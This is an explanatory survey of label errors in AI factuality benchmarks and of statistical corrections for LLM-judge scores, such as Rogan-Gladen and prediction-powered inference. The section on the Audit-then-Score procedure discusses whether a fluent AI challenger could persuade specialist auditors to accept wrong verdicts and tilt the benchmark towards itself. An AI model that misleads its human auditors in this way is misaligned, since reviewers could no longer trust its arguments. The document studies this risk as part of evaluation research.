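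The selection of examples explains much of this. An example could enter GrayFacts only if one of four strong models had contradicted its label and given a convincing explanation. Other strong models are likely to contradict the same labels, so their low scores are weak evidence of how well they handle ambiguity. Agreement between models partly avoids this circularity because it doesn't use the labels. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on 85.3% of ClearFacts and 69.2% of GrayFacts, which suggests that the GrayFacts examples were harder to judge.

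o1 called about 86% of the GrayFacts statements supported but scored only 9.4% against the original labels, so at least three-quarters of the disputes must have been over statements originally labelled "not supported".

Part of this conflict was about what counts as support. The screening models' prompt counted a claim as supported if the document "strongly implied" it, even without stating it explicitly. Seo and colleagues also wrote a stricter prompt, with nine sample cases, that told models to reject a statement if any of its information was missing from the document. Under the stricter prompt, the share of GrayFacts statements accepted fell from 85% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 82% to 52% for o3-mini. If the researchers had screened the labels with this prompt, the models would probably have disputed fewer of them.

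### Why 16% is not the error rate of the source test sets

Seo and colleagues warn against applying the 16% to the 14 original test sets, because they had filtered and sampled the examples first. Llama 3.1 405B read each statement without its document, and the researchers dropped about 42% as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as "The band will be inducted anyway." In samples of 100 statements, the filter kept 94 from one test set but only 15 from RAGTruth.

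Some of the dropped statements would have been clear to anyone with the document, which might name the band. Others would have been hard to label even with it, so the filter probably lowered the share of ambiguous examples in the audit.

Balancing the labels probably raised the share of errors. The researchers sampled almost equal numbers of supported and unsupported statements, but ClearFacts has 897 supported and 693 unsupported ones, so more than half of the corrections must have changed "not supported" to "supported". Godbole and Jia (2025) report in *Verify with Caution* that unsupported statements are a small minority in most of LLM-AggreFact. Sampling the two labels equally therefore gave more weight to "not supported", the label that was wrong more often. Choosing hard questions for SimpleQA Verified probably increased its share of faulty questions in a similar way.

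### Label errors in the TRUE benchmark

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) audited part of TRUE, a collection of 11 datasets for testing whether a text agrees with its source. The researchers took 160 examples from each of four datasets. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 judged every example under four differently worded prompts, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities. If the average verdict contradicted the label, two of the researchers relabelled the example without seeing the original label or the models' verdict.

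| Dataset | Kind of text | Labels disputed (%) | Labels wrong (%) | Lower bound for the whole dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | News summaries | 39.4 | 16.9 | 11.6 |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4 | 21.2 | 15.8 |
| VitaminC | Claims based on Wikipedia edits | 17.5 | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5 | 6.2 | 3.0 |

The lower bounds account for the small samples, but they treat every undisputed label as correct, so they leave out mistakes that the models shared with the labellers. The true error rates could therefore be higher than the estimates from the samples.

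The percentages imply that the models disputed about 182 labels, of which only 84, or 46%, were wrong. But when the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels they disputed were wrong.

In one example from BEGIN, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the statement "She is the nominee in 2016" was originally labelled "inconsistent". Nahum and colleagues counted this label as an error. The filter that Seo and colleagues used would probably have removed the statement before the audit, because readers can't tell from it who "she" is. The example could therefore raise the error rate in one study and be absent from the other.

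The corrections changed the ranking of nine models more than the ClearFacts corrections did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.5 between the original and corrected rankings. GPT-4 moved from third to first as its AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.93. DeBERTa-v3, a small model that the researchers had trained on other examples from the same datasets, dropped from second to eighth as its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.80.

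DeBERTa had probably learned the labellers' mistakes. Among examples whose labels changed, 58% were consistent with their source according to the new labels, but DeBERTa called only 36% consistent. That is close to the share it had predicted for examples whose labels stayed the same. The original test labels partly rewarded it for repeating the errors in its training data. (MiniCheck's fall needs another explanation, since its training data came from elsewhere.)

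The audit gave little if any advantage to GPT-4 and PaLM 2, which were used to flag the disputed labels. Their AUROCs rose by 0.12 and 0.10, while those of GPT-4o and Llama 3, which were not used for flagging, rose by 0.10 and 0.11. An audit led by language models may still favour language models in general.

### Newer models as critics

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used newer models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to audit two other TRUE datasets of news summaries. Two of the researchers reviewed all 41 disputed examples in QAGS-C and 100 of the 242 in SummEval. After relabelling, accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% for Gemini and from 86.0% to 90.2% for GPT-5 mini. Both models gained two to four points on SummEval, though the researchers partly extrapolated those gains from the 100 reviewed examples.

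These corrections mostly went in the opposite direction from those in ClearFacts. The share of summaries labelled hallucinated rose from 51.9% to 56.2% in QAGS-C and from 18.4% to 20.5% in SummEval. Yu and colleagues' review of RAGTruth also found "1.68× more hallucination cases than the original labels". Researchers therefore cannot assume that label errors run in a fixed direction and subtract them.

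The review method gave the models a strong influence on the final labels. The reviewers saw the original label and both models' reasons. If the two reviewers couldn't agree, a majority of five votes decided the label, and each model had one vote. When both models disagreed with a label, the final decision matched theirs in 70 of 84 cases (83%).

That is much higher than the 46% in Nahum and colleagues' study, where the reviewers saw neither side's verdict. The models' reasons may have persuaded the reviewers, but the newer models were also better, and the 84 cases include only cases on which both models agreed. A fairer test would show the reasons to half of the reviewers and hide them from the rest.

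### Verifiers that misjudge whole systems

People often use a verifier to estimate what share of a system's statements lack support. Godbole and Jia tested how well five verifiers do this on LLM-AggreFact. They compared the verifiers by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported statements a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported ones it rejects.

GPT-4 Turbo and a version of MiniCheck had almost the same balanced accuracy, 76.2% and 77.4%, but often rejected different statements. On five of 14 datasets, both rejected fewer than half of the statements that at least one of them rejected. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported statements and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck's two percentages were nearly swapped.

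Suppose that 20% of a system's statements are unsupported. A verifier with GPT-4 Turbo's rates on ExpertQA would reject 53% of the unsupported statements and 32% of the supported ones, so the measured share would be 36%. If its two error rates were swapped, it would reject 68% of the unsupported statements and 47% of the supported ones, and the measured share would be 51%. Balanced accuracy is the same in both cases, so it can't show which verifier gives the better estimate.

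On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 points, while another MiniCheck model with the same balanced accuracy overestimated it by 11.2 points. When a single unsupported statement made a whole summary count as wrong, these errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points.

Godbole and Jia assumed that the human labels were accurate when they calculated these errors, and they list this as a limitation. The later re-audits weaken that assumption. In Seo and colleagues' sample from the same interview dataset, corrections and removals cut the number of unsupported statements from 50 to 31. The original labels may therefore have overstated the error rate, and GPT-4 Turbo's low estimate may have been closer to the truth than it seemed. On RAGTruth, the verifiers reported more errors than the labels did, and Yu and colleagues later found many errors that the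 labels had missed. But the two verifiers' estimates for the interview summaries are 23.5 points apart, so they can't both be right, whatever the labels are.

Verifiers can also favour one system's style over another's. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported statements that copied most of their wording from the document. They also rejected supported statements more often when the wording differed from the document's. A system that copies heavily could therefore get a better score than an equally accurate one that paraphrases.

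To test rankings, Godbole and Jia checked whether verifiers and human labels agreed on which pairs of systems differed significantly. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about 26% of the pairs and MiniCheck about 20%. Each error was either a missed significant difference or a reported one that the human labels didn't show. None of the five verifiers reversed a significant difference, but the human labels couldn't separate most of the systems, because the systems were too similar and the samples too small.

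## Claims on which annotators and experts disagree

Correcting a benchmark's labels works only if each claim has one right label and reviewers can find it, and neither is guaranteed. In one study, raters split into two groups over about a fifth of the sentence pairs they judged, and the split reappeared in ratings the researchers had set aside. In the study by Huang and colleagues described in the previous section, specialists working alone judged 60.8% of the hidden test items correctly, whereas rejecting every item would have scored 83.9%.

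### Disagreement that more raters do not settle

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 pairs of sentences from each of five datasets. They asked 50 people per pair to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was, using a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After dropping unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 answers each.

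If disagreement is only noise, the answers for a pair of sentences should cluster around one value, with a wider spread for harder pairs. If people understand the sentences in two ways, the answers should form two clusters, and other raters' answers should fall into the same two. The researchers fitted both patterns to most of the answers and checked which better predicted ten answers they had held back. One cluster was enough for most pairs, but 20% had a substantial second cluster. Where the two patterns differed, the one with extra clusters usually predicted the held-back answers better. Raters disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

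Raters disagreed more, not less, when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave them more context. The variance of their answers was 0.34 when they compared two words on their own, 0.41 when the words appeared in sentences, and 0.56 when they saw a whole paragraph. For instance, most raters agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that this ruled out picnicking, while a smaller group still thought it possible. Fatigue from reading longer texts could explain some of the extra variance. But fatigue should scatter the answers rather than split them into groups, and the splits were more pronounced for sentences and paragraphs than for single words.

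Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) found in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* that fact-checkers disagree too. The later version of their dataset is called AmbiFC, short for fact-checking ambiguous claims. Crowd workers turned yes-or-no questions from Google searches into claims, such as "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild." Other workers compared each claim with sections of a Wikipedia page. Two workers read every section, and three more read it if there seemed to be evidence for or against the claim. Wikipedia says that sweet Italian sausage has added sweet basil, which refutes the claim for a cook, but perhaps not for someone who only wants to know which sausage is spicy.

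Agreement was low. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.36 overall and 0.52 for the introductions of articles.

Thorne and colleagues counted 20,366 disagreements between "supported" and "neutral", 10,778 between "refuted" and "neutral", and 6,248 between "supported" and "refuted". About one in six was therefore between opposite verdicts. Carelessness probably explains few of these disagreements, because workers broke the guidelines in only 3.2% of the roughly 12,500 tasks that the researchers reviewed. But a worker can follow the guidelines and still overlook a sentence, so some of the disagreements involving "neutral" were probably mistakes rather than different readings.

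Other claims had no single answer. For 15% of them, one section of the page supported the claim and another refuted it. For example, "The legal drinking age is 18" is true in the UK but false in the US.

Annotators can disagree even when only one answer is correct. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a task on which crowd workers disagreed because they found it hard to imagine a different scenario, though usually only one of their labels was correct.

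### What a majority vote discards

Suppose ten people check two claims. All ten call the first supported, but only six call the second supported. A majority vote labels both supported, so a verifier gets full marks for calling both supported with complete confidence.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski propose scoring a model against the full distribution of answers instead, for example with cross-entropy. If a share *s* of people call a claim supported and the verifier gives that label a probability *q*, then

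cross-entropy = −[*s* ln *q* + (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *q*)]

Lower is better. The table shows three verifiers' results on the second claim, where *s* is 0.6.

| Verifier | Probability of "supported" | Against the majority label | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | Right | 1.85 |
| B | 60% | Right | 0.67 |
| C | 40% | Wrong | 0.75 |

B gets the best possible score because its probability equals the share of people. C gets no credit under a majority vote, but it describes people's views far better than A does.

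The majority label on such a claim also depends on which raters were asked. If 60% of all possible raters would call a claim supported, a randomly chosen panel of five will reach the opposite majority 32% of the time, and a panel of 39 about 10% of the time. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski converted their slider answers into labels, the new majority matched the original label on only 65% to 79% of pairs, depending on the dataset, though some of the mismatch may come from the conversion.

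Models trained on single labels don't automatically learn how people's answers are split. For BERT, an early language model, the cross-entropy between its probabilities and people's answers was 0.37 on pairs where its preferred label matched both the original label and the new majority. Random variation alone would have produced 0.03. In one case BERT was certain and people were divided, and in another BERT was uncertain and people agreed.

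Scoring a verifier against the distribution of labellers' answers makes most sense when the aim is to predict how people understand a text, and is harder to justify for judging factual correctness. If four out of ten labellers confuse Lilongwe's latitude with its longitude, a verifier would get the best score by giving the wrong number a 40% probability of being correct. The split alone can't show whether the minority has a reasonable reading or has made a mistake, so someone has to examine the disputed claims.

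### Whether SAFE was "superhuman"

Google DeepMind researchers examined a sample of such disputes in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues, 2024). Their fact-checker, SAFE, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo according to DailyAI, splits a long answer into individual facts, searches Google for each one and reasons about the results. Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking* reports that SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 facts.

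The researchers then reviewed 100 of the disagreements, chosen at random, and judged SAFE right in 76. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* quotes their conclusion that AI agents "can achieve superhuman rating performance".

If that sample is representative, SAFE was more accurate than the crowd workers by at least 15 percentage points. The two disagreed on 28% of facts, and SAFE was right on 76% of those, while the workers were right on at most 24%. Because the sample is small, the gap could be as low as 10 points. The facts on which they agreed don't affect this gap, but they do affect SAFE's overall accuracy, because both may have made the same mistake.

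The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected to the word "superhuman", which he took to mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker" rather than better than a professional fact-checker. He compared it to calling chess software from 1985 superhuman. In a longer version of his post, reproduced by ForkLog, he added that he had found little information about the human raters. VentureBeat agreed that the claim would require a comparison with experts.

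It also matters who settled the disputes and what evidence they used. If SAFE's developers settled them knowing which verdict was SAFE's, they might have favoured it unintentionally. If the crowd workers could consult only Wikipedia, as FActScore's annotators did, but the final judges could search the whole web, workers who applied their own rule correctly would be marked wrong on true claims missing from Wikipedia.

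Huang and colleagues later tested SAFE, using GPT-4.1 as its model, on 621 sentences from AI-written research reports. It matched the benchmark's labels 55.9% of the time, while labeling every sentence as supported would have matched about 60%. SAFE accepted only 41% of the supported sentences, partly because it relies on short extracts from search results, and the evidence for a research claim is often spread across a paper. The scoring was also strict, since one unsupported fact made the whole sentence count as unsupported. Even so, SAFE's success against crowd workers on simpler facts did not carry over to specialist material.

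### Specialists and planted errors

The labels in that test came from PhD students who had published in the fields they were checking, including public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions, and three AI systems produced reports on them. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking, one from each system. The test set has 15 reports, which implies that only five students took part.

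The specialists labelled about 40 sentences per report as supported, inconclusive or contradictory. The researchers hid 143 items with known answers among these sentences. They made 120 of the items by inserting errors into real sentences. One altered sentence swaps the findings of two papers, and another changes one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The other 23 were supported sentences with a narrow claim and a clear citation. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

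People working alone judged 87 of the 143 items correctly, or 60.8%. Huang and colleagues report plain accuracy, which gives the altered items more than five times the weight of the supported ones. When the researchers scored automatic verifiers, they counted both "inconclusive" and "contradictory" as "unsupported". Under that rule, someone who always answered "unsupported" would have got 120 items right.

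The 60.8% is therefore a better measure of how often the specialists missed errors than of the quality of expert labels in general. The specialists caught between 53% and 73% of the altered items, depending on how many of the 23 supported items they accepted. If they accepted 95% of the supported items, they caught about 54% of the altered ones. At those rates, they would have been right about 84% of the time on the remaining sentences, 27% of which were unsupported. Natural errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the true figure could be lower.

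Having several specialists vote on a label may not make it more accurate. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that second annotators from a slightly different field often deferred to the first, which raises agreement but not accuracy.

### Auditing the disputes

Their alternative is a procedure called Audit-then-Score:

1. Specialists label the claims alone, which gives the first version of the benchmark.
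2. An AI agent, the challenger, checks every claim. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its own verdict with reasons and evidence.
3. An auditor compares the challenger's case with the existing one and accepts the change only if the challenger's is stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark.
5. The challenger receives its score on the new version.

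The same specialists acted as auditors for three challengers in turn. The second and third used DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own verifier, which reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them.

| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Hidden items judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 85.3% |
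| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 90.9% |

The "four rounds" in the paper thus include the one without a challenger. The specialists beat the 83.9% score for always answering "unsupported" only in the last two rounds. By the end, they must have caught at least 89% of the altered items, up from at most 73%, so they did get better at finding errors. It is unknown whether they also got better at recognising true claims, because the 13 hidden items they still got wrong could all have been supported ones, in which case they rejected more than half of the 23 supported items.

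The audits took less time than the original labelling, accounting for 34.5% of the specialists' total time. The experiment had no group that rechecked the disputed claims without reading an agent's argument, so some of the gain may have come from checking the claims a second time.

### Whether a fluent challenger can mislead auditors

An agent can also argue well for a wrong verdict. Huang and colleagues published what happened to each hidden item in a set of percentages that match Round 1. Converted into counts, they are:

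| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist right at first | 64 items, all still right | 23 items, 4 changed to wrong |
| Specialist wrong at first | 40 items, 32 corrected | 16 items, all still wrong |

The specialists accepted the agent's corrections 80% of the time when it was right and 17% of the time when it was wrong. They reached 115 right answers, compared with the 104 they would have reached by copying the agent every time. At these acceptance rates, auditing would improve the labels as long as the agent was right in more than about 18% of disputes.

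Those rates come from the weakest of the three challengers, and the 17% is based on four items. A stronger agent makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes may be more convincing. Huang and colleagues did not test a deliberately misleading agent, but they did hide the agents' quality from the specialists and warn them that both the agents and their own earlier labels contained errors.

Blind checks on two other datasets provide some further evidence. For SciFact, a set of scientific claims, experts compared DeepFact-Eval's explanation with the benchmark's without knowing which was which. They preferred DeepFact-Eval's in four of the ten cases they could resolve, so they did not automatically favour the model's argument. For ExpertQA, experts relabelled 30 disputed claims without seeing either verdict and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. However, they could use language models while checking,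 and those models may share some of DeepFact-Eval's mistakes.

### Drift towards the models that revise the labels

Like the audits in the previous section, this procedure may favour the models that raise the disputes. DeepFact-Eval raised disputes in two of the three rounds and then scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark with GPT-4.1. The best rival, GPT-Researcher, raised none and scored 69.1%.

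The audits probably don't explain all of DeepFact-Eval's lead. SmolAgents had also been a challenger but scored only 68.8%, and no rival beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden items, whose answers were fixed before any audit. But the size of the lead is uncertain, because the benchmark's remaining errors are likely to include mistakes that DeepFact-Eval shares with the specialists.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could tune the benchmark to the reasoning style of its challengers and auditors. They plan to publish numbered versions with lists of changes, and to start a new audit only when a challenger outperforms the current benchmark on the hidden items. Experts will recheck the labels once updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

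There is little evidence yet on whether these safeguards work, since most of them concern future updates. The researchers tested a stricter rule that required both a specialist and an AI auditor to approve a change. It raised accuracy on the hidden items from 86% to 88% in Round 2 but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in Round 3, a difference of one item. About a month after the audits, the specialists relabelled ordinary claims and gave the same answer 92.7% of the time. This shows that their views were stable, but they could see all the agents' arguments while relabelling, so it doesn't show that their answers were correct.

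Future audits will mostly use AI auditors. In the researchers' tests, an agent that audited another agent's verdicts always did better on the hidden items than the audited agent had alone. But a mistake that the challenger shares with the existing label will still never reach an AI auditor.

The hidden items are meant to reveal any decline in accuracy, but they are much better at detecting errors that auditors miss than supported claims that auditors wrongly reject. If challengers persuaded auditors to reject another 20% of supported claims, accuracy would fall by about 15 points on the remaining claims, 73% of which are supported, but by only about three points on the hidden items. Adding more supported items to the hidden set would make this decline easier to detect.

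## Correcting a score for known labelling errors

Checking every label in a large benchmark is expensive, so evaluators can instead have people label a small random sample, measure how often the automatic scorer is wrong on it, and use those error rates to correct the overall score. For one judge and one model, this correction changes the measured hallucination rate from 81% to 45%, the rate people found. But applying the same error rates to another model's answers leaves its rate at 99%, although people found 51%.

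### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave the standard correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. For hallucination labels, it uses three quantities:

- The measured rate is the share of all answers that the judge labels hallucinated.
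- Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that the judge labels hallucinated. False acceptances lower it.
- Specificity is the share of correct answers that the judge labels correct. False rejections lower it.

The earlier formula for measured accuracy also works for hallucination rates. The positive label is now "hallucinated" instead of "correct", so sensitivity and specificity swap places:

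measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The hallucination labels from Valjakka and colleagues provide an example. People found 134 hallucinations in Llama 3 8B's 300 answers. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 missed one of them and wrongly flagged 110 of the 166 correct answers. It therefore flagged 243 answers, or 81.0%. Its sensitivity was 133/134, or 0.993, and its specificity was 56/166, or 0.337. The corrected rate is

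(0.810 + 0.337 − 1) / (0.993 + 0.337 − 1) = 0.447

The corrected score exactly matches the human rate, 134/300, because the error rates were estimated from the same answers as the score. The match confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show how well the correction works on new answers.

### Why each model needs its own calibration

A calibration set is a human-labelled sample used to measure a judge's errors. Reusing one model's calibration set for other models would save labelling, but assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them. The table shows the results of applying the error rates from Llama's answers to all three models, using GPT-5.4's labels under both prompts.

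| Prompt | Model | Measured (%) | Corrected with Llama's error rates (%) | Human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Llama 3 8B | 81.0 | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| Faithfulness | Gemma 2 9B | 79.3 | 39.6 | 38.0 |
| Faithfulness | Mistral 7B | 99.0 | 99.2 | 51.0 |
| Correctness | Llama 3 8B | 47.0 | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| Correctness | Gemma 2 9B | 37.7 | 32.7 | 38.0 |
| Correctness | Mistral 7B | 58.7 | 59.6 | 51.0 |

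Under the faithfulness prompt, the borrowed rates work well for Gemma and fail for Mistral. GPT-5.4 accepted 34% of Llama's correct answers and 32% of Gemma's, but only 2% of Mistral's, which were longer. The formula attributes Mistral's extra flags to extra hallucinations, although nearly all of those flags were false rejections.

The correctness prompt makes far fewer errors, but the borrowed error rates still move Gemma's and Mistral's scores away from the human ones. Gemma's raw score was almost exactly right. Its corrected score is off by five points, which could be partly due to chance because the correction depends on only 33 labelling errors in Llama's answers.

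Fiedler shows that borrowed error rates can also distort a comparison. In the biology test described earlier, where the judge wrongly ranked Qwen above Gemma, correcting both models' scores with one shared calibration set increased Qwen's false lead. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
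| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ (explained below), separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Separate calibration removes the confident wrong answer, but the Rogan-Gladen interval is then too wide to be useful. PPI++ identifies the correct winner but overstates the lead, and its interval does not contain the true value.

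### How uncertainty grows

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags correct and hallucinated answers equally often. Dividing by *J* magnifies any error in the measured rate. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, GPT-5 mini had a *J* of 0.91 on TruthfulQA, so a one-point error would become 1.1 points after correction. GPT-5.4's *J* under the faithfulness prompt was 0.33 for Llama and 0.02 for Mistral, so the same error would grow to three points for Llama and 49 for Mistral.

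The error rates are uncertain too, because they come from a limited number of human labels. Let *P* be the measured rate on *n* answers and *h* the corrected rate. If the calibration set contains *m*₁ hallucinated and *m*₀ correct answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*P*(1 − *P*)/*n* + *h*² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁ + (1 − *h*)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/*m*₀] / *J*²

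The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate. Having the judge label more answers shrinks only the first of the variance's three terms, and the other two shrink only if people label more answers.

Lee and colleagues say that about 200 human labels can give an interval less than ten points wide for a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Their example is favourable because the judge accepts 30% of all answers, as it would if every answer were wrong. The estimated accuracy is therefore zero, and the interval can extend only upwards. If the judge accepted half of all answers, the formula would give an interval about 21 points wide for the same 200 labels, and narrowing it to ten points would take nearly 900 labels.

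Choosing which answers to label can reduce the uncertainty in the corrected score. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten correct and ten incorrect answers, then labelling more of whichever kind adds most to the uncertainty. For GPT-5.4's faithfulness labels on Llama, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from specificity, so most of the extra labels should go to correct answers.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The researchers checked it on 164 pairs, where it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and used these rates to correct its labels on 65,704 pairs. To include both sources of uncertainty in the interval, they repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new values for sensitivity and specificity.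 They acknowledge that the method assumes the error rates are the same across all pairs.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which dates from 2023, corrects the score by subtraction. People and the judge both label a small sample, and the difference between their rates is the judge's average error. PPI subtracts that error from the judge's rate on the large set:

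estimate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

A refined version, PPI++, adds a weight *λ*:

estimate = human rate on the sample + *λ* × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting *λ* = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting *λ* = 0 leaves out the judge's labels. PPI++ sets *λ* to the value that gives the narrowest confidence interval, so *λ* is near zero when the judge's labels carry no information.

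Suppose GPT-5.4, with the faithfulness prompt, flags 80.0% of a large new batch of Llama's answers, one percentage point less than in the labelled sample. PPI then estimates a hallucination rate of 43.7%, PPI++ with its best weight of about one half estimates 44.2%, and Rogan-Gladen estimates 41.6%. If the sample and the batch come from the same source, the one-point difference is probably noise, and Rogan-Gladen overcorrects by tripling it.

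If the new questions are easier, however, Rogan-Gladen can be the better method. If Llama's true hallucination rate fell by ten points, the share of flagged answers would fall by only 3.3 points, and so would the PPI estimate unless it used a new sample from the new source. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan-Gladen remains accurate when the true rate changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

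*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for these methods. The table applies the formulas to a hypothetical case in which people label 300 of Llama's answers and GPT-5.4 labels 10,000 others, with the error rates that Valjakka and colleagues found.

| Method | Faithfulness prompt, 95% interval (points) | Correctness prompt, 95% interval (points) |
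|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±5.6 | ±5.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±12.4 | ±4.7 |
| PPI | ±5.6 | ±3.9 |
| PPI++ | ±5.1 | ±3.6 |

With the faithfulness prompt, adding 10,000 judge labels to 300 human labels improves precision almost not at all, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate is much less precise than one based on the human labels alone. With the correctness prompt, a PPI++ estimate using 300 human labels is about as precise as one based on 730 human labels without the judge.

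Savings that large may be unusual. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. GPT-5.4 is far stronger than Llama 3 8B, so the limit doesn't apply to the example, but it could apply when a benchmark's makers test the newest models.

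### Tests on real judge labels

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They used 10% of the votes for calibration, or 41 to 49 votes per pair of models, and repeated the test with 1,000 random splits. The two judges were poor, with *J* between 0.14 and 0.46. Rogan-Gladen's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information. PPI's were 35 to 44 points wide, and PPI++'s were 27 to 30. PPI++'s intervals included the true value about as often as they should, whereas some intervals based on raw judge scores never included it. But the usual formula gives an interval at most 26 points wide from the human votes alone, so these judges seem to have added nothing.

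Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena would make the Rogan-Gladen estimate more precise than one from human labels alone, though GPT-4.1 mini would on an easier benchmark. Their formula implies that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the Rogan-Gladen estimate to be more precise.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that high agreement with people is not a reason to skip the correction. In simulations with numerical scores, the risk of finding a difference that did not exist peaked when agreement was at the level usually called "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias can look statistically significant. The risk was also present with yes-or-no labels and Cohen's kappa.

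Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its labels and human labels is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. When GPT-5.4 judges Llama's answers, the squared correlation is 0.17 with the faithfulness prompt and 0.61 with the correctness prompt.

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) recommends dividing the questions into groups and correcting each group separately when a judge is better at some questions than others. For example, a judge may be reliable on the capital of France but not on the best way to cook a hamburger. For factuality benchmarks, grouping by answer length would be sensible, since judges and people disagree more about long answers.

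Fiedler recommends publishing *J* for each model and the difference between the models' values, all with intervals. Even reassuring values don't guarantee an accurate correction. In mathematics, where Gemma and Qwen were practically tied, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, yet Rogan-Gladen with shared calibration gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points. PPI++ gave a lead of 0.9 points, with an interval that included a tie.

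### What a correction cannot decide

These methods all treat the human labels as the truth. Llama's corrected rate is 44.7% because the annotator labelled factual correctness. If the annotator had labelled faithfulness to the reference instead, many of the 110 "false rejections" would have been correct, and the corrected rate might have stayed near 81%. The formula would work equally well in both cases, so it can't show which rate a benchmark should report.

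Removing a known bias can also make a score worse if the intended criterion shares that bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for judges that prefer longer texts. The correction helped when extra length added nothing useful. But on SummEval, where people also gave longer summaries higher scores, the share of the best summaries that the method identified fell from 0.52 to 0.43.

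Some items, like the ambiguous claims in the previous section, have no single right label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects the choice of a judge for ratings such as whether a comment is toxic. In their test of five commercial models, the judge that looked best by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable ratings per item. They argue that the same problem undermines PPI, which treats one human label per item as correct.

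### Scoring the same answers under several rules

When more than one rule is defensible, researchers can score the same answers under each and report the range of scores and whether the ranking changes. Social scientists call this a multiverse analysis. *IPMAN* (2026) describes it as testing one hypothesis under every data-processing method that the researchers consider justifiable.

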